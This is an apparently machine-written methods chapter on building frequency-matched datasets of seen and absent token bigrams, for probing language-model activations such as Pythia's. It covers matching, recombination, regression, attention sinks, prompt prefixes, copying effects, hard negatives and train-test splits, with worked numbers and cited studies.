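The most direct remedy is to find a seen partner for each absent pair (a, b). The partner is a seen pair (a′, b′) whose tokens are about as common:

|log c(a) − log c(a′)| ≤ τ and |log c(b) − log c(b′)| ≤ τ

With base-10 logarithms and τ = 0.1, the counts in each position can differ by a factor of at most 1.26. Logarithms are appropriate because a difference of 100,000 occurrences is large for a token that occurs 200,000 times but trivial for one that occurs 50 million times. The program removes each seen pair from the pool once it is matched, and discards absent pairs that have no partner.

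Matching on the expected count alone isn't enough, because the probe reads the activations at the second token, whose frequency can still differ between the groups. A pair whose tokens occur 10 million and 100,000 times has an expected count of 3.3, and so does a pair with those counts reversed, but their second tokens differ in frequency by a factor of 100.

Dagan and colleagues used a simpler version in their test with pairs of verbs. They ranked the verbs by frequency and paired each with its neighbour in the list, so they didn't have to choose a tolerance. At the top of the list, neighbours can be fairly far apart in frequency. "Make" occurred 14,782 times and "take" 12,871 times, a difference of 15 percent. Lower down, the counts are often identical, as for "fetch" and "renegotiate" with 35 each. But equal counts don't guarantee comparable words. At the very bottom, "stupefy", which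 occurred once, was paired with "meeet", a typing error that also occurred once.

Chambers and Jurafsky measured how much the choice of decoy matters. Each test item has a verb, a noun that occurred with it in a newspaper article, and a decoy noun, and the method being tested must pick the original noun. They chose the decoys in three ways: at random from a wide range of frequencies, at random from the original noun's frequency bucket, or by taking the nearest noun in a list sorted by frequency. The test set had 6,767 pairs, and random guessing would be right half the time.

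| Method for picking the original noun | Random decoy | Same bucket | Nearest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the noun occurred with the verb in training | 91.5% | 89.1% | 79.5% |
| Similarity to nouns that occurred with the verb | 93.9% | 82.7% | 68.1% |
| How often the words occur near each other on the web | 74.3% | 70.4% | 59.4% |

Every method did worse as the decoys became closer in frequency to the originals. The similarity method lost almost 26 points. It was the best of the three with random decoys, but with matched decoys the simple count from the training text beat it by more than 11 points. Poor matching can reverse a comparison between methods as well as inflate the scores. The buckets only partly solved the problem, probably because they were wide. Their upper limits were 4, 10, 25, 200 and 1,000 occurrences, and the last bucket held all nouns above 1,000.

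Even the nearest-frequency decoys had a small bias. Chambers and Jurafsky always took the next noun up the frequency list, so the decoy was never rarer than the original. A researcher building a set of bigrams can avoid this bias by alternating between the next token up and the next one down.

Tolerance matching has a similar problem. Within the permitted range, absent pairs tend to have the rarer tokens, for the reason given above. Every match can be within the tolerance even if the absent pairs' tokens are on average 10 percent rarer than their partners'. One can check for this by averaging the signed frequency differences (absent minus seen) separately for each position. If either average is clearly below zero, the tolerance is too wide.

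A strict tolerance can also discard most of the data. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) is a set of test sentences with common and rare words. White and Arase matched sentence pairs from the common-word and rare-word groups one to one by length in tokens. On average, they could keep 33.6 percent of the pairs when lengths could differ by one token, and 20.7 percent when lengths had to be equal. They matched only on length, whereas bigrams must be matched on at least two properties.

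Finally, the matched groups contain different tokens. The seen group might have more names and the absent group more verbs, even though their token frequencies match. A probe could use that difference to tell the groups apart, and frequency matching would not reveal it.

### Sampling within frequency bins

A researcher can also divide the tokens into frequency bins and draw the same number of seen and absent pairs from each combination of bins, instead of finding a partner for each pair. Four bins between 100,000 and 10 million occurrences, each covering half a power of ten, give 16 combinations of first and second token. This method is easy to program and describe, and it shows at which frequencies the set has enough pairs.

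In the highest combination of token frequencies, where each token occurs more than about 3 million times, practically no pairs are absent by chance, so any absent pair is missing for another reason. In the lowest combination, many pairs are absent but few are frequent. If both tokens occur 100,000 times, a pair that occurs 1,000 times is 30,000 times as common as expected by chance, so it is probably a fixed phrase or a name.

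White and Arase built their sentences in a similar way, starting from BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a language model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. They regenerated all 67 of its sentence types with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, making 1,000 sentence pairs of each type in each band. They then looked up neighbouring content words, such as a verb and its object, in COCA, a large corpus of American English.

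| Band | Occurrences per million words | Word pairs missing from COCA |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.2–316 | 17.7% |
| Tail | 0.25–1.6 | 71.3% |
| Extreme tail | 0.016–0.16 | 86.3% |

The bands were meant to vary only the frequency of single words, but they changed the novelty of the pairs almost as much. A researcher who compares seen and unseen pairs has the reverse problem, because the two groups can also differ in the frequency of their single words.

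When a combination of frequency band and sentence type had fewer than ten suitable words, White and Arase filled up the list with the words nearest in frequency. For one type of sentence with "there", only 11.9 percent of the crucial words in the grammatical Tail sentences were in the Tail band, and none of those in the extreme-tail sentences were in the extreme-tail band. White and Arase therefore interpret these sentence types cautiously. In a bigram dataset, it is better to leave such a combination empty, because tokens from other bands bring back the frequency difference that the bins are supposed to remove.

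They also compared sentences within each band and sentence type by how common their word pairs were in COCA. Models chose the grammatical sentence 75.8 percent of the time in the quarter with the least common word pairs and 78.0 percent in the quarter with the most common. So the familiarity of the pairs had little effect on this task once word frequency was roughly constant. Some of the remaining effect may still come from single words, since the most common words in the Head band are 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

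Wide bins can leave seen and absent pairs seriously mismatched in token frequency. In a bin from 1 million to 10 million occurrences, a pair whose tokens each occur 1 million times has a 3.6 percent probability of being absent by chance. If both tokens occur 2 million times, the probability is about one in 600,000. Nearly all the pairs absent by chance therefore have both tokens near the bottom of the bin, while the seen pairs are spread over all of it. A bin from 1 million to 1.26 million is much better, but the probability still falls from 3.6 percent at the bottom to 0.5 percent at the top. Even with narrow bins, the researcher should therefore compare the average log counts of the two groups within each bin.

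White and Arase took word frequencies from a general database because they tested models with different training data. For Pythia, the bins can be based on c(a) from the training text.

### Recombination

Recombination goes further than matching by using the same tokens in both groups. It exchanges the second tokens of two seen pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), to form (a, d) and (c, b). If both new pairs are absent from the corpus, all four pairs go into the dataset. Otherwise, the four are discarded and the exchange is tried with two other seen pairs.

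For example, swapping the second tokens of "velvet curtain" and "lunar orbit" gives "velvet orbit" and "lunar curtain". Each of the four words occurs once in a seen pair and once in an absent pair, in the same position both times. In the table of pair counts, such a set occupies the four cells where two rows meet two columns, with high counts on one diagonal and zeros on the other.

Keeping each word in the same position in both groups is important because a probe could otherwise learn which words belong in second place. For example, reversing the seen pairs "velvet curtain" and "lunar orbit" to get "curtain velvet" and "orbit lunar" would use the same words in both groups, but the second token would be "curtain" in a seen pair and "velvet" in an unseen one.

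#### What it guarantees

Suppose a classifier gives each pair a score that is the sum of two parts, s(first token) + t(second token). The parts can be log counts, embedding lengths or any other properties of single tokens. For the two seen pairs, the scores add up to

s(a) + t(b) + s(c) + t(d)

and for the two absent pairs to

s(a) + t(d) + s(c) + t(b)

These are the same four terms in a different order, so seen and absent pairs have the same average score. This holds for every set of four, and so for any dataset made of such sets.

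Therefore, no such score can classify all four pairs correctly. Suppose the classifier labels a pair "seen" when its score is above some threshold k. Both seen pairs would need scores above k, for a total of more than 2k, and both absent pairs would need scores of k or less, for a total of at most 2k. This is impossible because the two totals are equal. The same argument applies if low scores mean "seen".

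However, three out of four is possible. The table has two sets, one where the exchanged tokens have very different frequencies and one where their frequencies are similar. The example uses invented counts, treats each word as a single token, and sets N to 300 billion. The score is log₁₀ c(first) + log₁₀ c(second).

| Set | Pair | c(first) | c(second) | Expected count | Pair count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
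| 1 | (social, security) | 50,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,500,000 | 15.18 |
| 1 | (velvet, curtain) | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 12.08 |
| 1 | (social, curtain) | 50,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 200 | 0 | 13.78 |
| 1 | (velvet, security) | 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 13.48 |
| 2 | (velvet, curtain) | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 4.0 | 9,000 | 12.08 |
| 2 | (lunar, orbit) | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 20,000 | 12.04 |
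| 2 | (velvet, orbit) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 0 | 12.00 |
| 2 | (lunar, curtain) | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 | 4.4 | 0 | 12.12 |

In set 1, the seen and absent pairs both have an average score of 13.63. But a classifier that answers "seen" whenever a pair's score is above 14 gets three of the four pairs right, missing only "velvet curtain". If every set combined a pair of very common tokens with a pair of much rarer ones, this rule would be 75 percent accurate on the whole dataset. Equal averages therefore don't guarantee that token frequency is useless for distinguishing seen pairs from absent ones.

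#### Why the exchanged tokens should be similar

Expected counts multiply the two token counts instead of adding them, so recombination doesn't make them equal. The expected counts of the two seen pairs add up to (c(a)c(b) + c(c)c(d))/N, where c(c) is the count of the token called c. Those of the absent pairs add up to (c(a)c(d) + c(c)c(b))/N. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

(c(a) − c(c)) × (c(b) − c(d)) / N

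In set 1 this is 49 million × 28.8 million / 300 billion = 4,704, so the seen pairs have a far higher total than the unseen pairs, 5,004 against 300. In set 2 it is −100,000 × 200,000 / 300 billion, or about −0.07, which is negligible.

The difference disappears if either the two first tokens or the two second tokens have equal counts, but it is best to match both. All four pairs then have nearly the same score and nearly the same expected count, as in set 2, so a single threshold for the whole dataset will usually put all four on the same side. This gives two correct answers out of four, which is no better than guessing.

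Set 1 has another weakness. With expected counts of 100 and 200, its two absent pairs could not be missing by chance.

#### Finding the sets

The researcher sorts the frequent pairs into narrow bins by the counts of both tokens, then tries exchanging tokens only between pairs in the same bin. Each new pair must pass the same tests as any other absent pair, including the round trip through the tokenizer and the search for capitalized forms.

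Suppose a bin has 1,000 frequent pairs whose tokens all occur about a million times. There are 499,500 ways to choose two of them. Each exchanged pair is absent by chance 3.6 percent of the time, so both are absent in about 0.13 percent of cases, or about 640 sets. Many of these sets overlap. If each seen pair can be used only once, there can be at most 500 sets, and chance absences will yield fewer. With tokens that occur 3 million times, chance produces almost none. The corpus will contain more usable sets than chance produces, but only because some pairs are absent for reasons of grammar or meaning.

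When squares are scarce, a ring of three pairs also works. Recombining (a, b), (c, d) and (e, f) gives (a, d), (c, f) and (e, b). The proof of equal averages is the same, but the guarantee is weaker because a score based on single tokens can classify five of the six pairs correctly.

#### What it cannot rule out

A score that uses only the second token gets exactly half of a recombined square right, because it can't distinguish (a, b) from (c, b). Pythia's first MLP depends only on the current token, so a probe on its neurons should do no better than chance on new sets. If the probe does better, there is an error in the dataset or the code.

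But recombination doesn't control for properties of the combination itself. "Velvet curtain" names a familiar object and "velvet orbit" doesn't, and no score of the form s + t can capture that difference. A probe that separates the four pairs may have detected familiarity, sense or grammar.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used a looser form of recombination on word fragments. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words. Each token kept its position, so "ing" from "directing" could appear only at the end of a nonword. They then recorded the last token's activations in each layer of Llama 2 7B. A classifier labelled each test item by the four most similar training items.

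The classifier was close to chance in the first few layers, improved sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent in layer 13. Early activations depend mainly on the current token, so the poor start is consistent with shuffling having removed most of the differences between single tokens.

For words of three or more tokens, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token, where accuracy reached only 61 percent. They conclude that the high score at the last token comes from recognizing whole words, because the earlier tokens of a word also often occur together. The 61 percent may be more relevant to research on bigrams. In a three-token word, it measures how well the activations distinguish two fragments that belong together from two that don't, before the word is complete. However, some shuffled fragments surely occur together in other words, which would lower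 the score.

Their nonwords are also gibberish, so the 89 percent could reflect strange spelling. A second test with nonwords that look like possible English words gave a similar pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. Shuffled fragments can easily form pairs that the tokenizer never produces, so anyone who adapts the method to bigrams should look up each shuffled pair in the corpus and run the round-trip test.

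### Adjusting by regression

The fourth remedy leaves the groups as they are and removes the effect of frequency by calculation. It needs one number per pair, such as the activation of a neuron or the model's surprisal at the second token. The researcher fits

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × unseen + β₂ × log c(a) + β₃ × log c(b) + error

where "unseen" is 1 for absent pairs and 0 for seen ones. The coefficient β₁ is the estimated difference between an absent and a seen pair with equally common tokens. Adding the logarithm of the expected count would change nothing, because it is just log c(a) + log c(b) − log N, which the equation already contains.

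Regression uses every pair, including those that strict matching would discard. It also works with a graded measure of exposure, such as log(1 + c(a, b)), in place of the seen and unseen labels.

Regression can mislead if the assumed shape of the frequency effect is wrong. Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on the second token, and is 1 for tokens that occur 100,000 times and 0 for those that occur a million times or more. The seen pairs are divided equally between second tokens with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million occurrences, and the absent pairs between those with 100,000 and 1 million. Fitting a straight line with a separate term for the label gives β₁ = 0.2, which implies that absent pairs activate the neuron more, although the label has no effect. At 1 million occurrences, the only frequency that both groups share, the activation is 0 for both.

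Curved terms or a separate coefficient for each frequency bin would help in this example, but no formula can make up for a lack of overlap between the two groups. If the dataset has no absent pairs with second tokens above 10 million occurrences, the estimate for such tokens is an extrapolation.

Probes add a difficulty because they use hundreds of activations at once. A researcher can regress each activation on the log token counts, using only the training items, and train the probe on the residuals. This removes only the part of the frequency effect that the regression captures, and a probe may still detect the rest by combining many small residuals.

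Regression is therefore most useful after matching, when only small differences remain. In a recombined set, it also tests the construction. The label there is uncorrelated with every score of the form s + t, so adding the two log counts should leave β₁ exactly unchanged. If β₁ changes, the set isn't balanced. A term for the product log c(a) × log c(b) is still worth adding, since recombination doesn't balance products.

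### Common tokens or sensible pairs

Matching makes the tokens of absent pairs as common as those of seen pairs, but it tends to make the absent pairs stranger. Suppose a sensible pair typically occurs ten times as often as independence predicts. If its tokens occur a million times each, its average count should be about 33, so it will almost never be absent. Its chance of being absent rises to 37 percent only when its tokens occur about 173,000 times each. Absent pairs of common tokens are therefore mostly pairs that nobody has a reason to write, and sensible absent pairs tend to contain rare tokens.

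The best-known set of seen and unseen word pairs illustrates the problem. Keller and Lapata (2003), in *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams*, built it from the 100-million-word British National Corpus. They paired each of 30 adjectives with three nouns it modified in the corpus, one each from a high, medium and low band of pair frequency, and with three random nouns it never modified there. They left out proper nouns and nouns with fewer than 10 occurrences per million words. Repeating the procedure for noun–noun and verb–object pairs brought the totals to 270 seen and 270 unseen pairs.

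In each part, the 30 chosen words appear equally often in seen and unseen pairs, as in recombination, but their partners only had to exceed the minimum frequency. The noun–noun part is the most useful for activations at the second token, because the repeated word comes second ("television broadcast" is seen, "chain broadcast" unseen). In the adjective–noun part, the second word is the unmatched partner.

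Many of the unseen pairs are odd, such as "hungry tradition", "guilty wartime" and "naughty protocol". *Learning to Predict Novel Noun-Noun Compounds* (2019) notes that Keller and Lapata generated them at random and weren't trying to make plausible combinations. They wanted to test whether web searches could supply the missing counts. Google searches returned hits for all but seven of the 270 pairs, though some hits were accidental, such as "hungry" at the end of one sentence and "Prey" at the start of the next. A larger news corpus of 350 million words still lacked 236 of the 270.

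If the same procedure were applied to the Pile, few pairs would be absent by chance. In 300 billion words, a noun at the minimum frequency would occur 3 million times, and the rarest adjective, at 1.9 per million, would occur 570,000 times. The expected count for that pair is 5.7, so it would be absent by chance only 0.3 percent of the time. Every other pair has a higher expected count.

Using rarer words makes absent pairs easier to find, but it can also make sentences less natural and harder to judge. White and Arase asked three native speakers to rate the naturalness of their grammatical sentences from 1 to 5. For the sentence types on which the models got worse with rare words, the average rating fell from 3.28 in the Head band to 2.27 in the extreme tail. The raters were also asked to choose the correct sentence in each pair. When they couldn't decide, they blamed unknown words in 1.8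 percent of cases in the Head band and 53.8 percent in the extreme tail.

Some pairs of fairly ordinary words make sense but never occur, at least in smaller corpora. Ross and colleagues crossed 12 adjectives with 102 nouns and kept the 798 of 1,224 combinations that make sense. Of these, 180 never occur in C4. People's answers about these 180 pairs varied no more than their answers about frequent pairs, and *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) takes the agreement on many of them as evidence that people interpret new combinations in a shared way. The design could also supply recombined squares, because the same adjectives and nouns occur in many pairs. But compiling the list took human judgment, and some of the 180 pairs would probably occur in a larger corpus.

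#### Exchanging tokens of the same part of speech

A simple improvement is to recombine only pairs with the same grammatical structure, for example adjective–noun pairs with other adjective–noun pairs. "Velvet orbit" is strange but grammatical, so a probe can't separate it from "velvet curtain" by detecting bad grammar.

Restricting the bigrams to one grammatical structure requires a program that labels parts of speech, and such programs make mistakes. Many English words are ambiguous without context, such as "orbit", which can be a noun or a verb. The program Keller and Lapata used had an error rate of 3 to 4 percent, so they chose adjectives that it almost always labelled as adjectives. The restriction also narrows the conclusion to the chosen structure, and it doesn't ensure that the exchanged pairs make sense. Choosing words from related subjects would help with that, but the closer the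 subjects, the more likely it is that somebody has already written the exchanged pairs. For example, "velvet ribbon" makes sense but is surely in the Pile.

#### Plausibility ratings

Researchers can also have people rate how plausible the pairs are and match the groups on those ratings. Keller and Lapata had 21 to 41 people rate each group of 90 pairs relative to a reference item. On average, people rated seen noun–noun pairs about 2.6 times as plausible as unseen ones and seen verb–object pairs 1.9 times as plausible. Unseen adjective–noun pairs were rated slightly higher than seen ones. Different people rated the seen and unseen pairs, so these comparisons are rough, but the ranges of ratings overlap enough for matching. For example, the most plausible unseen noun–noun pair scored higher than the average seen one.

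Collecting plausibility ratings takes considerable effort, since a set of 1,000 pairs with 25 raters per pair needs 25,000 judgments. Raters also disagree. For unseen pairs, one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at only 0.55 to 0.64. People may also find a pair plausible partly because they have encountered it before, so matching on plausibility can remove some of the familiarity effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

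Automatic ratings are cheaper than human ratings but less accurate. Keller and Lapata estimated counts for the unseen pairs from the counts of words with related meanings. These estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.30 to 0.37, so ranking absent pairs by the counts of similar tokens is only a coarse filter. Web counts correlated more strongly, at 0.47 to 0.60, but a pair with many web hits is unlikely to be absent from the Pile. A large language model could also rate the pairs, but if its training data included the Pile, its ratings would partly depend on whether each pair occurred there, and matching on them would again remove some of the effect.

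#### Rare pairs instead of absent ones

The last option is to accept exchanged pairs that occur one to nine times instead of requiring them to be absent. Somebody wrote these pairs, so they are more likely to make sense, although some will come from garbled files. They are also much easier to find among common tokens. By chance, a pair with an expected count of 10 occurs one to nine times in about 46 percent of cases and is absent in only 0.0045 percent. Tokens can then occur about 1.7 million times each, and recombined squares are plentiful.

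Using rare pairs instead of absent ones weakens the claim, because the experiment then compares pairs that appeared thousands of times in training with pairs that appeared a few times. If a probe fails to separate them, a few occurrences may have been enough for the model to learn the rare pairs. Even a successful probe can't support a claim about entirely new pairs. With enough data, a researcher can build one dataset with rare pairs and another with absent pairs, using tokens from the same frequency bins, and check whether the absent pairs merely stand out as odd.

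## Putting the pairs in context and splitting them for training and testing

The activations at the second token of a pair depend on all the tokens up to that point, so the text before the pair can affect the results. A researcher can give the model the pair alone, put the same neutral prefix before every pair, or use pairs inside natural text.

| Presentation | Example | Advantage | Main problem |
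|---|---|---|---|
| Pair alone | velvet curtain | No other text can affect the result | The first token is in an abnormal position |
| Fixed prefix | An end-of-text marker, then "Here are two more words from the list: velvet curtain" | The context is the same for every pair | The text is somewhat artificial |
| Natural text | The usher pulled back the velvet curtain | The input resembles the training text | The context differs between seen and unseen pairs |

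A fixed prefix is usually the best choice for a first experiment.

### Why the first position is abnormal

The first token has nothing before it, so attention at that position can't add information about other tokens. But every later position can attend to the first token.

Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between positions separately. A head divides its attention among the available positions in shares that must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. In many models, most of it then goes to the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call this an attention sink.

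In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads had a sink on natural text and 91 percent on random tokens. Even the 14-million-parameter Pythia has sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on text from the Pile, 18 percent of its heads had a sink. Pythia-70M therefore very likely has some, though probably fewer than large models.

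From about the second layer of Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream is much longer than those of other tokens. But its value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes on, are unusually short. A head can therefore put most of its attention on the first token and get very little information from it. These attention sinks seem to arise at least partly because a head's attention shares must add up to 1. When Gu and colleagues trained models without this constraint, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

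If the input is only a pair (a, b), a is in this abnormal position. The activations at b contain information about a only if attention carries it there. Some of that information will reach b, particularly in the earliest layers, but the attention sink could cause a weak result.

Pairs of identical tokens, such as "bye bye", don't work. Gu and colleagues prove that with Pythia's method of encoding positions, identical tokens at the start of a sequence all have the same activations. The activations at the second "bye" would be the same as at the first, so the probe couldn't detect that there were two.

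The model also had few training examples of any particular pair at the start of a sequence. Pythia's training sequences have 2,048 tokens, so only one in 2,047 adjacent pairs is in the first two positions. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in the corpus would have appeared there about five times.

### Adding a fixed prefix

With a prefix, the first token of the prefix becomes the sink and the pair is in an ordinary position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes a similar remedy for training, which is to add a placeholder token that serves as the sink instead of a real word. For a model that is already trained and has no special start marker, Gu and colleagues use the end-of-text marker as the first token.

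One extra token may not be enough. In different analyses for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski left out the first two, three or eight positions. They left out eight because those positions produced extreme activations. To choose how many tokens to put before the pair for Pythia-70M, a researcher can measure the average length of the activation vectors at each of the first 20 positions in a few hundred passages, and put the pair where the average has levelled off.

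No prefix is completely neutral. Its last token, p, forms a bigram with the first token of each pair, and some of these bigrams are more common than others. In a recombined set this difference cancels out, because both groups contain the same first tokens. The count of the three-token sequence (p, a, b) doesn't cancel out, because it is always zero for an absent pair but can be high for a seen one. Suppose "velvet curtain" occurs 9,000 times in the corpus, 1,500 of them after "the". If the prefix ends in "the", the model's input contains a three-token sequence that occurred 1,500 times in training. To study the pair itself, a researcher can choose a last token that rarely comes before the seen pairs, and drop any pair whose three-token sequence occurs in the corpus.

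The wording of a single prefix could also affect the result. A simple safeguard is to write five prefixes, train the probe on prompts with four of them and test it on prompts with the fifth. If all the prefixes have the same number of tokens, the prompts will be the same length and need no padding. The program should check that each encoded prompt ends in the two intended tokens.

### What natural text adds

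Natural text is closest to what the model was trained on, but an absent pair doesn't occur in the training corpus. A researcher can search for the pair in other text, which will turn up few examples, or insert it into an existing passage.

Inserted pairs may not fit the topic of the passage. If a passage about a theatre contains "velvet curtain" and the researcher replaces "curtain" with "orbit", the new word is out of place after "stage" and "audience", whether or not "velvet orbit" appears in the training corpus. A probe could detect the topic mismatch instead of the unfamiliar pair. One remedy is to insert all four pairs of a recombined set into the same passages, half about theatre and half about astronomy. "Curtain" and "orbit" then fit the topic equally often in seen and absent pairs.

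If a passage containing a seen pair comes from the training corpus, the model may have been trained on the whole passage, perhaps several times. A passage containing an absent pair cannot appear in that corpus, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting memorized passages. It helps to take passages from the Pile's held-out text, but even that text can contain common quotations and standard phrases. It therefore also helps to look up how often the last three, four and five tokens of each passage occur together in the training files.

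### Copying from earlier in the text

An article about social security usually contains the phrase many times. After the first mention, the model can predict "security" after "social" by copying, even if it learned nothing about the pair in training.

Two attention heads in different layers can do this together as an induction-head circuit. At each position, the first head adds information about the preceding token, so the position of "security" also records that "social" came before it. When "social" occurs again, the second head finds the position that follows the earlier "social" and retrieves "security" as the likely next token.

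Copying also works for arbitrary pairs. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) trained tiny two-layer models on lists of random token pairs. After each list, the model got the first token of each pair again, in a different order, and had to predict its partner. Every list had new random pairings, so the model couldn't rely on pairs it had learned in training. Standard transformers were nearly perfect on lists of up to 4,096 pairs.

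Brösamle also tested copying in natural text, with models of 29 to 834 million parameters trained on educational web pages. The test used pairs that occurred at most 100 times per 10 billion training tokens and appeared more than once in the same document. These were mostly parts of names and technical terms, such as "Traffic Separation Scheme". Brösamle measured each model's surprisal at the second token of a repeated pair, then replaced all earlier occurrences of the pair with random tokens and measured the surprisal again.

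The study compared standard transformers with two alternatives. One compresses all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. The other, developed by Brösamle, has attention heads that each use only the latest exact match. When the two occurrences were 8,000 to 16,000 tokens apart, the earlier one lowered the surprisal by 0.7 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in the largest fixed-memory model and by 2.1 nats in the largest exact-match model. The second token therefore became about twice as probable in the fixed-memory model and eight times as probable in the exact-match model. Standard transformers, the type Pythia belongs to, did better than both at this distance. Results for the smaller models were mostly similar, so Pythia-70M can very likely copy too.

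If seen pairs come from natural passages and absent pairs are inserted, more of the seen pairs will have occurred earlier in the same passage. A probe could then separate the groups because the model copies from earlier text. The safest rule is to exclude every passage where either token appears before the pair. Excluding only earlier occurrences of the whole pair isn't enough. An earlier "velvet jacket", for example, makes the model more likely to predict "jacket" after "velvet" and less likely to predict "curtain" or "orbit". For the same reason, each prompt should contain only one pair.

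Researchers can also use copying to test a finished probe, by writing an absent pair twice in one prompt and comparing the probe's output at the two occurrences. If the output moves towards "seen" at the second, the probe is probably responding partly to how predictable the token is, since the pair is still absent from the training text.

### Hard negatives

To find neurons that detect "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used hard negatives, which are examples that share one of the two words with the target. A neuron that responds to "security" alone would be enough to separate passages that end in the phrase from random passages.

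They began with the thousand most common pairs of alphabetic tokens in the Pile's test set and removed those in which one word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From the rest, they picked 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each compound they collected passages of 24 tokens and probed the activations at the last token. The target numbers for "social security" would be:

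| Ending of the passage | Example | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | social security | 2,000 |
| First word without the second | social media | 4,000 |
| Second word without the first | national security | 4,000 |

A neuron that responds to every "security" responds to all 2,000 positive examples but also to 4,000 negative ones. Its recall, the share of positive examples it responds to, is 100 percent, but its precision, the share of its responses that are correct, is 33 percent. A neuron that responds to any word after "social" gets the same scores because it also responds to "social media". A neuron must respond to the combination "social security" to score 100 percent on both measures.

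Accuracy is a poor measure here because a probe that rejects every example is right 80 percent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is 0 for a probe that rejects everything, 0.5 for the "security" neuron and 1 for a perfect probe.

Many neurons performed almost perfectly on this task but, as described earlier, also activated on unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues call the task easy and suspect that other cues in the passages helped. For example, the words before "social security" are often about pensions or benefits.

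Looking at a neuron's strongest activations can also mislead. For the Pythia-70M neuron that activates on "prime factors", 16 of the top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens of text are fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

### A high score from units that detect something else

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with many more phrases to compare neurons with transcoder features. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce roughly the same output from the same input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the layer's neurons, and only a few are active at a time. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, while its transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer.

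They counted phrases in a billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and kept the 11,614 that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough negative examples. From these they took the 1,500 with the highest PMI. Each phrase had 3,200 passages, 1,600 that ended in the phrase and 800 of each of the two kinds of hard negative.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.6, and two negative ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

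Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons. In their detailed results for Gemma, only probes that combine eight neurons fit this figure, with AUCs of 0.982 to 0.991 depending on the layer. They also selected the best single neuron or feature for each phrase, searched FineWeb for the text that activated it most strongly, and checked whether that text contained the phrase.

| Model and type of unit | AUC of single units, by layer | Phrase in the top text |
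|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.964–0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 21.7% |

Qwen's single neurons had AUCs around 0.95, but almost none of those selected responded most strongly to the target phrase. Another Qwen transcoder had about the same AUC as the one in the table, but only 2.6 percent of its selected features passed the check. AUC is therefore a poor guide to what a unit detects in ordinary text.

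A unit can separate a phrase from other text almost perfectly and still activate mostly on other text, partly because any one phrase is rare. Suppose a unit activates on all 3,000 occurrences of a phrase in a billion tokens, and on 0.1 percent of all other tokens. It then activates about a million times elsewhere, so only 0.3 percent of its activations are on the phrase.

### Present in the text or seen in training

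These probing sets test whether a known pair is present in the current text, not whether it occurred in training. "Social security", "social media" and "national security" were all in the training text, so the positive and negative examples would all be labelled "seen". Each probe is also specific to one phrase, so a probe for "social security" can't classify "velvet curtain". A probe for familiarity has to work on pairs it was not trained on.

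A probe's high score for detecting a phrase doesn't show that the model learned the phrase as a unit. The activations at the phrase's second word contain information about that word and usually about the previous one, and the probe may be able to combine the two itself. To check this, a researcher can insert pairs that never appear in the training corpus, such as "velvet orbit", into text and train the same kind of probe to detect them. If these probes do equally well, the scores for familiar phrases don't depend on familiarity.

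Hard negatives are still useful in a seen-versus-unseen experiment if the negative pairs are absent from the corpus. In a recombined set, each hard negative shares one token with a seen pair. For example, "velvet orbit" shares only the first token of the seen pair "velvet curtain", and "lunar curtain" shares only the second.

### Splitting by token

Splitting the pairs randomly between training and testing is unsafe because a probe can memorize individual tokens. If "security" comes second in 20 seen pairs and no absent ones, the probe can learn that "security" means "seen" and apply this to test pairs that contain it. A token-disjoint split prevents this because no token in the training pairs appears in the test pairs, in either position.

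The four recombined sets below illustrate such a split. The labels are invented.

| Set | Seen pairs | Absent pairs | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | velvet curtain, lunar orbit | velvet orbit, lunar curtain | Training |
| 2 | velvet jacket, lunar eclipse | velvet eclipse, lunar jacket | Training |
| 3 | marble statue, email server | marble server, email statue | Training |
| 4 | copper kettle, legal counsel | copper counsel, legal kettle | Test |

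Sets 1 and 2 share "velvet" and "lunar", so they must go on the same side of the train-test split. Sets 3 and 4 share no tokens with any other set and could go on either side.

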